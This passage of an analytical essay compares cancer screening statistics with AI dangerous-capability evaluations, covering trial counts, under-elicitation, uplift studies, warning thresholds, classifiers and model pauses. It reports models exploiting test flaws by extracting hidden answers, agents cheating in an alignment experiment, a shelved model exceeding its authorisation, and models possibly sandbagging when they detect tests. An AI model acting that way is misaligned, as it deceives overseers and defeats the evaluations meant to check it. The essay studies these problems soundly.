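Testing several capabilities at once requires more trials of each, because every capability tested adds a chance of wrongly clearing the model. With ten capabilities and a worrying rate of 1%, the simplest correction raises the number of trials needed per capability from 299 to 528.

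Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential procedure, in which testers review the evidence as it comes in and stop once they have enough. When the capability is absent, the procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that capabilities were absent had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

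METR runs six trials of each task. If a model failed all six, that would rule out only success rates above about 39% on that task. Six trials per task are enough for METR to estimate average performance across more than a hundred tasks, but not to show that a model can't do one particular dangerous thing.

The figures in the table also assume independent trials. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers often write many versions of the same prompt, and that models tend to respond to them in similar ways. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 trials are worth about 88 independent ones, and would rule out a success rate of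 about 3.4% rather than 1%. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate, but it shows how the number of prompts in a test can overstate the strength of its evidence.

### Blind spots that tests share

Even thousands of failures show only that a model can't do something under the conditions tested. Those conditions include the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Researchers call the first result under-elicitation, meaning that the test failed to bring out what the model could do. Repeating the test with the original scaffold would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing the higher rates.

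METR found that repeated runs on the same task often had the same outcome. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%. With independent failures, it would then fail all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. With the pattern METR found, it would do so on about 34%.

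Some of those constant failures are probably correct negative results, because GPT-5 couldn't do the tasks. Others may be on tasks it could do with a better scaffold or more computing time. Six failures look the same in both cases, so a developer can't estimate how much the test misses just by repeating it.

A test also stops being useful once nearly every new model passes it, because it can't show whether the latest model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last, and so can't warn of the next threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that OpenAI described one of its biology tests as "reaching saturation" when it evaluated its o3 model. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Claude Mythos Preview has completed all of AISI's simulated attacks. It still failed one of them in 7 out of 10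 attempts, which means that simulation can measure some further progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Cheating makes it harder to compare one test with the next. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether it counted runs as successes or failures when the model tried to exploit flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Either choice could give a misleading impression of the model's progress, because a model that breaks the rules to find an answer hasn't done the task but has shown another ability that might be dangerous.

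Repeated tests could also all miss the same ability if a model detects that it is being tested and withholds that ability each time.

### Running different tests

AI developers can test a model far more often than a cancer programme can test a person. A bowel programme gets one or two stool samples every couple of years, and most people won't accept much more. Developers can copy a model and test it thousands of times in a day, with different prompts, tools and scaffolds. They can also keep old models and retest them when someone invents a better method.

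Repeating a test catches cases it missed by chance, and adding a different test can catch cases that the first always misses. The test in the earlier example misses half of cases on a single run and 30% however often it is repeated, so running it six times still misses 30%. Running it three times and a different test of the same quality three times misses only 10%, provided the two tests' blind spots are unrelated. The HPV test helps cervical programmes in a similar way, by finding lesions that a smear would miss.

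Varying the tests helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Two sets of questions give little extra protection if testers run both with the same inadequate scaffold. A long series of attempts by one person also counts for less than it seems. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. Another trial would mean starting again, ideally with a different expert.

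One good test can still be as reassuring as thousands of poor ones. Kaur compares an expert search that would reveal harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones with a fixed list of prompts, each of which would reveal it in 0.1% of unsafe models and 0.05% of acceptable ones. An expert search that finds nothing is then as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts that find nothing. These rates are invented. To judge how reassuring a real negative result is, developers need to know how often the search succeeds on unsafe models, which they could measure by trying it on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

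Even skilled testers can miss some of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that negative results are reassuring about misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Evaluators may realistically be better than amateurs, but this is much less realistic for governments. AISI says that confidence that a model can't do something should fall as its results approach a threshold. This is sensible because a small improvement in the scaffold might then push the model over it.

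Uplift studies are much harder to repeat because they need human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, since missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also warns against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of no effect, and recommends testing whether the effect is small enough to rule out a danger. Recruiting for and running such a study takes time. If it takes a year while capabilities double every four months, the results will apply to a model three doublings behind the newest.

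## Choosing whom to test and confirming positive results

Developers can't run an uplift study on every model, just as cancer programmes can't give everyone a colonoscopy. Cancer programmes ration the expensive test by inviting people who are more likely to have the disease and by confirming only the positive results from a cheaper test. Both practices make a positive result more trustworthy, but they don't find the cases that the cheaper test missed.

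### Reworking the count

The formula for positive predictive value is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of people who have the disease divided by the number who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by a fixed amount:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16. A base rate of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, which become 16 to 199, or a probability of about 7%. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 16 to 19, or about 46%.

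Suppose everyone with a positive result has a confirmatory test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and the two tests make independent errors. A positive result on the second test multiplies the odds by another 47.5.

| Of 10,000 people tested | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 500 |
| Cases found by the first test | 40 | 400 |
| False alarms from the first test | 498 | 475 |
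| Share of positives that are true | 7% | 46% |
| Cases left after confirmation | 38 | 380 |
| False alarms left after confirmation | 10 | 10 |
| Share of confirmed positives that are true | 79% | 98% |
| Chance of disease after a negative first test | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Targeting a high-risk group finds ten times as many cases with the same number of tests, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. A confirmatory test removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 2 of the 40 cases the first test found, so the two tests together have a sensitivity of only 76%. Targeting also makes a negative result less reassuring, because a high-risk person who tests negative is ten times as likely to have the disease as a low-risk person who tests negative.

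The 79% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. If a tenth of the false alarms had a cause that always produced a false positive on the second test too, about 59 false alarms would be confirmed instead of 10, and only 39% of confirmed positives would be true.

### Targeting among heavy smokers

NLST, the American trial in which CT screening reduced lung cancer deaths by 20%, admitted only heavy smokers, but their risks still varied widely. In *Targeting of low-dose CT screening according to the risk of lung-cancer death*, Kovalchik, Tammemagi and colleagues (2013) sorted the participants into fifths by their estimated risk of dying of lung cancer within five years. The risk was 0.15% to 0.55% in the lowest fifth and more than 2% in the highest.

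| Fifth of risk | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people per year | People with a false alarm for each death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 1,648 |
| Second | 3.5 | 181 |
| Third | 5.1 | 147 |
| Fourth | 11.0 | 64 |
| Highest | 12.0 | 65 |

CT prevented fewer than 100 deaths in the whole trial, so the figure for any one fifth of participants is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the trend. The 60% of participants at highest risk accounted for 88% of the deaths prevented. Scanning only them would have cut the number of people screened per death prevented by about a third.

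It would not have made the scans more specific, since the same 60% accounted for 64% of the people with false alarms. False alarms were easier to justify in this group because there were more deaths to prevent.

Excluding the lowest-risk fifth would have lost only 1% of the benefit. Also excluding the next fifth would have lost another 11%, which is harder to justify.

### Scanning people who never smoked

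Hospitals in Taiwan began promoting CT scans in the mid-2000s, often to women, fewer than 5% of whom smoked. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that early-stage diagnoses in women rose sixfold between 2004 and 2018, from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 a year, while late-stage diagnoses went from 18.7 to 19.3. Chest operations on women rose from about 800 a year in 2000 to 8,000 in 2018. Five-year survival more than doubled, but the death rate barely changed. The study estimates that 7,000 to 12,000 women were overdiagnosed.

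In *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers*, Xu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that such estimates are too high. If air pollution and other causes were making lung cancer more common, screening may have prevented the expected rise in late-stage cancers, while better drugs could have held the death rate down.

This is possible, but if none of the extra early cancers were harmless, the true rate of lung cancer among Taiwanese women must have risen by 60% in 14 years. The Taiwanese study reports that exposure to tobacco smoke, cooking fumes and air pollution fell over that period, but Xu and colleagues cite research linking a rise in one type of lung cancer to worsening air pollution. Some of the increase may be real, but overdiagnosis probably explains most of it.

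In 2022 Taiwan's government began paying for scans for heavy smokers and people with a family history of lung cancer. The ASCO Post's *Taiwanese Program Shows Potential for Detecting Early Stage Lung Cancer* reports that 49,508 people had a scan in the first year, 4,406 had a positive result and 531 had cancer. A breakdown of these cancers in the Taipei Times (2023) implies a detection rate of about 1.4% among people with a family history and 0.6% among heavy smokers.

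Family history is a much better criterion than heavy smoking for detecting lung cancer, but it may be a worse one for preventing deaths. *Cost-Effectiveness of Public-Funded Biennial Low-Dose CT Lung Cancer Screening in Taiwan* uses a model built on the programme's records to estimate that screening reduces lung cancer deaths by 26.9% overall and by 30.2% among heavy smokers. The reduction must therefore be smaller among people with a family history. These figures are projections because the programme is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on deaths.

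A high positive predictive value can be misleading for the same reason. *Lung Cancer Screening and Interception* describes TALENT, a Taiwanese study of 12,011 people who had smoked little or not at all but had another risk factor, such as family history or exposure to cooking fumes. Of those with a positive scan, 14.0% had cancer, compared with 3.6% in NLST. But positive predictive value counts every cancer found, including any that would never have killed the patient.

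The most favourable evidence comes from a Chinese study that offered a single scan regardless of smoking history. Aerts, in *Can the benefits of lung cancer screening be extended to never-smokers?*, reports that lung cancer mortality over about seven years was 55% lower among the almost 12,000 people screened than among the 114,392 who were not. The study was not randomized, and 55% is implausibly large for one scan when three scans in NLST reduced mortality by 20%. People who accept a scan are probably healthier to begin with. In another Chinese study, which Xu and colleagues cite, deaths from all causes were 31% lower among those screened, a far larger difference than lung screening could produce.

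Xu and colleagues also cite a model in which preventing one death requires scanning 6,162 people at average risk who never smoked, or 353 people who meet the American smoking criteria. They propose scanning people who never smoked but have other strong risk factors, and monitoring slow-growing spots instead of removing them. That is more defensible than scanning everyone, but randomized trials in Japan and China have yet to show whether it saves lives.

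### Selecting by age

Cervical and bowel screening programmes choose people mainly by age. USPSTF recommends offering bowel screening to all adults from the age of 45, even if they have no other risk factors. USPSTF's *Cervical Cancer* (2024), a draft recommendation, covers women from 21 to 65. These recommendations don't cover people at especially high risk, such as women with HIV or people with certain inherited bowel conditions, who get separate care.

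Screening by age is still a form of targeting, because risk rises with age. In the United States, about 20 in 100,000 people in their forties develop bowel cancer each year, compared with 105 in 100,000 people aged 60 or over. Starting at 45 also misses few cases, because nearly 94% of bowel cancers occur at that age or later. Selecting people by smoking history can miss far more. In a Japanese study cited by Xu and colleagues, scanning only people with at least 30 pack-years of smoking would have missed 72.9% of the lung cancers found, though some of those were probably harmless.

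Cervical programmes raised the base rate mainly by looking for high-grade lesions as well as cancer. Only 7.6 in 100,000 American women developed cervical cancer in 2021, in a population where most women have smears. If each cancer were detectable for five years, about 4 women in 10,000 would have one at any time, and fewer than 1% of those who tested positive on the test in the table would have cancer. High-grade lesions are far more common, so including them makes many more positive results correct, although most of these lesions would never become cancer.

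AI developers can make the same trade by testing for a warning level below the dangerous one. More models will reach the warning level, so more positive results will be correct, but some of those models will never become dangerous.

### Which AI models to test

Governments select AI models for scrutiny mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce any serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers of models above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a model.

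Regulators can use training compute to choose which AI models to test, much as lung screening programs use pack-years. Compute doesn't measure dangerous capabilities directly, just as pack-years don't measure disease, but it is roughly related to them and is available before anyone has run a test. Developers similarly test their most capable model first and assume that if it can't do something dangerous, their weaker models can't either.

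This kind of selection changes which errors matter. Suppose that half of the models selected had a dangerous capability. With the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 94% of positive results would be true, so they would need little confirmation. But a model that tested negative would still have a 17% chance of having the capability.

Selection can miss smaller models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that first appeared at 10²⁶ operations could be reached with less compute than the EU's threshold after about two years. Specialised models can also be dangerous at a much smaller scale. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that biological design tools may do more than chatbots to increase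 the worst harm an attacker could cause.

Training compute also excludes inference compute, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. If the user can easily check whether an attempt worked, as a hacker often can, paying for more attempts makes a weak model dangerous without further training.

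Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what testing the leading models can achieve. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and AISI put the gap at four to eight months. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its best model may have only a few months before a similar ability is available without restrictions. Open-weight models have also often had less testing. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025 and found no published information on biological risk tests from four of them, including the open-weight developers Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

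### Uplift studies as confirmatory tests

The cheap first test in AI is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On one of the hardest benchmarks, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and leading models scored higher. An uplift study can then test whether a high-scoring model would help an amateur.

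Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory experiment with 153 novices mentioned at the start (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They randomly gave participants either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

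That is about four people against five, too few to settle much. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. If AI had doubled the success rate, a study of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. It would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. So the result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase novices' success rate, but only weak evidence that they did not help at all.

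Other results from the experiment suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, so it is also consistent with AI having no effect.

The experiment ran between June and August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. If the experiment had found a large effect, people would already have been using the tested models for months.

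Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running them for every release might cost too much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past studies to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a new study only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift was worrying. This is a sensible way to limit the use of an expensive test, but there are few past studies, and the prediction matters most for models more capable than any in those studies.

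Unlike a colonoscopy, an uplift study may not be more accurate than the test it follows. Ho and Berg point out that it can exaggerate the danger if researchers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It can also understate the danger if participants have less time or determination than a real attacker.

### Tests that can only rule danger out

Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on a biology benchmark probably adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Real laboratory work takes manual skill and equipment, which written questions can't test. In screening terms, these benchmarks have high sensitivity and low specificity.

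Suppose a benchmark flags 99% of dangerous models and half of the safe ones. If a developer initially thinks its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a negative result lowers that to about 0.2%, but a positive result raises it only to 18%. The test is therefore useful mainly while models still get negative results.

In 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it added stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. Ho and Berg did not think existing tests were strong evidence of this danger, but they considered Anthropic "largely justified" because the tests made the danger plausible and no better evidence was available.

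The opposing argument is that precautions cost money and take useful tools away from honest users, who can reasonably ask for proof that the precautions are needed. A high benchmark score is unlikely to persuade anyone to withhold a model, which would cost far more than adding safeguards. If developers write a slightly harder test each time a model passes one, they could build a dangerous model before they have any test convincing enough to make them stop.

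How much proof a developer needs depends on which precaution it is considering. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the loss the precaution causes divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, withholding the model causes a loss of 20, and either would prevent 50 units of harm if the model were dangerous. Safeguards are then worthwhile above a 2% chance of danger, and withholding the model only above 40%. An 18% chance would justify safeguards but not withholding the model.

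The southern Indian trial of visual inspection, in which staff could treat women on the spot, offers some support for acting before a positive result is confirmed. But immediate treatment made sense there because the treatment was minor and many women would not have come back.

Waiting for confirmation also gives developers an excuse to delay. They run most of these tests themselves, and Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find. A developer could avoid some suspicion of this by stating in advance which results would lead it to add safeguards and which would lead it to withhold a model. That works only if others can interpret the results. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant added risk. Ho and Berg point out that this would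 require a score of 125%, unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale.

### Screening for rare threats

Some statisticians argue that screening large populations for rare problems is bound to fail. *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* makes this argument with examples including lie detectors, scanning of private messages, and mammography. The argument applies when the problem is rare, the test is uncertain, and following up a positive result does harm. False alarms then far outnumber real cases, and making the test stricter to reduce them means missing more real cases.

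If a government used the first test in the table to look for 100 would-be attackers in a population of 10 million, the test would flag 80 of them, along with about 500,000 innocent people. Even after the confirmatory test, which is better than any available for a real lie detector, about 10,000 innocent people would still be under suspicion, along with 76 attackers.

The cancer programmes show that screening can work even when the condition is rare. Bowel programmes test millions of people, and most positive results are false alarms, but the programmes still save lives because a colonoscopy can usually show safely whether a positive result was correct. The objection that rarity makes screening fail is strongest where no comparable follow-up test exists, as in the search for attackers.

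AI evaluation lacks a reliable confirmatory test, but it involves far fewer subjects. Suppose developers test 40 models a year, two of which are dangerous. At 95% specificity, they can expect about two false alarms, or about 20 if they test each model for ten separate capabilities. Experts could spend weeks investigating each alarm, which would be impossible with 500,000 people. A false alarm that delays a major model is expensive, but missing a dangerous model would matter more, and at 80% sensitivity the chance of missing at least one of the two is 36%.

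The objection again applies fully when companies monitor how people use a model after release. Suppose 100 of the 100 million conversations on a service each day are dangerous. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 80 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless ones.

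## Whether AI has a stage at which action still works

Flagging a dangerous model or a dangerous conversation helps only if someone can still prevent the harm. The sigmoidoscopy trials showed both that bowel cancer has a recognisable earlier stage and that removing growths at that stage prevents cancer. But being able to recognise an earlier stage doesn't guarantee that acting on it will help. In the ovarian trial, a blood test found cancers earlier, but deaths did not clearly fall. Similarly, evidence that developers can detect a danger from AI early doesn't show that their response would prevent the harm.

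### Precursor capabilities and safety margins

A precursor capability is an ability that evaluators expect models to gain before a more dangerous one. For example, models might be able to spot mistakes in a virology protocol before they can guide a novice through making a virus. The term is looser than in medicine, because a precursor capability only has to appear first, whereas an adenoma itself grows into the cancer.

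Developers use precursors to leave a safety margin. They set a warning level below the dangerous one and presume that a model still under it is safe to develop somewhat further. Barnett and Thiergart found this idea stated in early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and implied in OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scaling. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

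Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- models with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
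- models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams, starting with AI research.

Most of these describe something already dangerous, so a developer gets a margin only by acting before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic did this when it added ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The policy used to have an earlier warning level for AI research, but Anthropic dropped it as its models seemed to be nearing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. A revision in February 2026 kept only the higher one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but admitted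 that a crossing was getting harder to rule out.

The remaining threshold may not be far off. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall rate of AI progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a major cause. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is relevant to the second condition, but the estimate covers only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't show whether that condition has been met.

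### When the warning might not come

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can guarantee a warning. Even if developers test often enough to catch a precursor that appears shortly before a dangerous ability, the ability may appear without the expected precursor, or the two may appear together because they have the same cause.

A better scaffold is one such cause. If the warning level were 20% and the danger level 60%, the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting software vulnerabilities from 5% to 71% would have taken the model past both at once. A margin measured in training compute does not protect against such a jump, because the jump requires no further training.

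Models can also learn skills from material that a user puts in the prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from the prompt. Its near misses therefore don't show how far it is from doing the whole task.

A lack of early warning is less serious if the worry is that people will misuse a model, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. But if the worry is that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own, training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous, so early warning matters most in this case. Tests are also least trustworthy here, because such a model might deliberately do badly on them.

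### Warnings that did come

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that some dangerous capabilities have risen visibly over several generations of models. Ho and Berg found that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on biology benchmarks in early 2023 but clearly above them on most by mid-2025. Claude 3 Opus did not reach even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, but Anthropic added protections for Claude Opus 4. In cybersecurity, OpenAI decided to treat its models as High almost seven months before it decided to treat them as Critical.

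This is good evidence that warnings often come, at least in biology and cybersecurity. It doesn't show that they always will, the claim Barnett and Thiergart dispute. Average scores can rise steadily while one skill improves suddenly.

In biology, the problem so far has been an unresolved warning. Nine months after introducing the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low or that it was high. Pathologists can usually tell an adenoma from a cancer by examining the growth, but AI developers have no comparable way to tell the warning stage from the dangerous one.

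### What a developer can still do

A developer has fewer options as a model moves from plan to public use. Those options depend largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it.

| Stage | What the developer can still do | What may already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delay, improve security and training methods | – |
| After training | Retrain, restrict or shelve the model | Someone may have stolen the weights |
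| In use inside the company | Monitor the model, limit its access, stop using it | The model may have caused damage or influenced its successor |
| Available as a service | Block requests, restrict users, withdraw the model | Users may have done harm with it |
| Weights published | Very little | Anyone may have a copy with no safeguards |

In the first four stages action can still work, but the evidence that it does work varies from one measure to another.

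### Safeguards and restricted access

The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions, and outsiders can earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic also suggested having a model that is cheap to run scan conversations and a stronger one examine anything suspicious, much as a colonoscopy follows a positive stool test.

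Anthropic found these protections feasible at a reasonable cost and has kept them in place. This shows that they are tolerable, as a medical treatment must be, but evidence that they work has to come from attempts to break them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company compared it with the programmes it ran between April and September 2026, which rewarded outside participants for finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined, and in October Anthropic declared that goal met.

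This brings the company closer to meeting Barnett and Thiergart's condition that evaluators must outperform attackers. But a better search for holes makes a model safer only if the developer fixes them and later searches find fewer. People looking for holes to earn rewards may also be a poor stand-in for a government weapons programme.

OpenAI restricted access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen these restrictions through a special programme (*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, 2026).

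Restricting access makes sense for cybersecurity because defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It depends on choosing trustworthy testers and on the refusals remaining effective for everyone else. It does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an approved user.

### Keeping the weights secure

Classifiers and access limits protect only the copies a developer controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

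Anthropic acknowledges limits to its ASL-3 security. In May 2025, the month it introduced the protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security had to stop. Its February 2026 announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". For its more advanced thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt a somewhat lower RAND standard, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

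The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to say how much safer the model weights are now without knowing how serious those issues were. Like the number of cancers found by screening, the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many remain.

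### Retraining

Retraining is the closest counterpart to removing a lesion, because it changes the model itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

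share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20%, rather than the ordinary average of 25%. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

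For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours that the researchers proposed ideas for. That comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of about 150 attempts.

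The experiment most relevant to future models used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

These results suggest that developers can reduce bad behaviour quickly once they know how to measure it. But in two sycophancy runs with the full system, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, which developers would often need to do.

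Retraining a model against a test can also remove the sign the test detects without fixing the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks and kept one hidden because optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-run safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The risk is greatest for problems that are hard to measure, which Chen and colleagues' experiment left out.

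Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests may not remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. The experiment is therefore more encouraging about correcting a model's behavior than about removing a dangerous capability.

### Holding a model back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Here a developer clearly acted on a bad result before the public could use the model. But the result concerned the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and a shelved model still needs protecting from theft and careless internal use.

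Anthropic has since gone further by delaying a model before training it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also held back one model from full internal use. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

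Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided it needed better security and training methods before building a more powerful model. A developer can therefore act at the earliest stage without a positive test, but outsiders then have no test result to check the decision against.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, if capabilities double every four months, six weeks is only about a third of a doubling. That is long enough to repair known security flaws but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

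Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a future law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines rapid self-improvement unfolding over six more generations of Claude. In that case, waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Outside testers had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for only two weeks, so a wait of the same length leaves almost no time to act on what they find. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step.

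### Capabilities that come back

Once a doctor has removed an adenoma, that growth can't become cancer, though the patient may develop others. Recurrence is a harder problem for AI developers. The next model will probably have the same dangerous ability as the last one and may be better at it, so the safeguards have to work again for each new model.

Other developers can also reach the same ability. Open-weight models, which nobody can recall after their release, are an estimated three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so one company's restraint may delay general access to an ability by less than a year.

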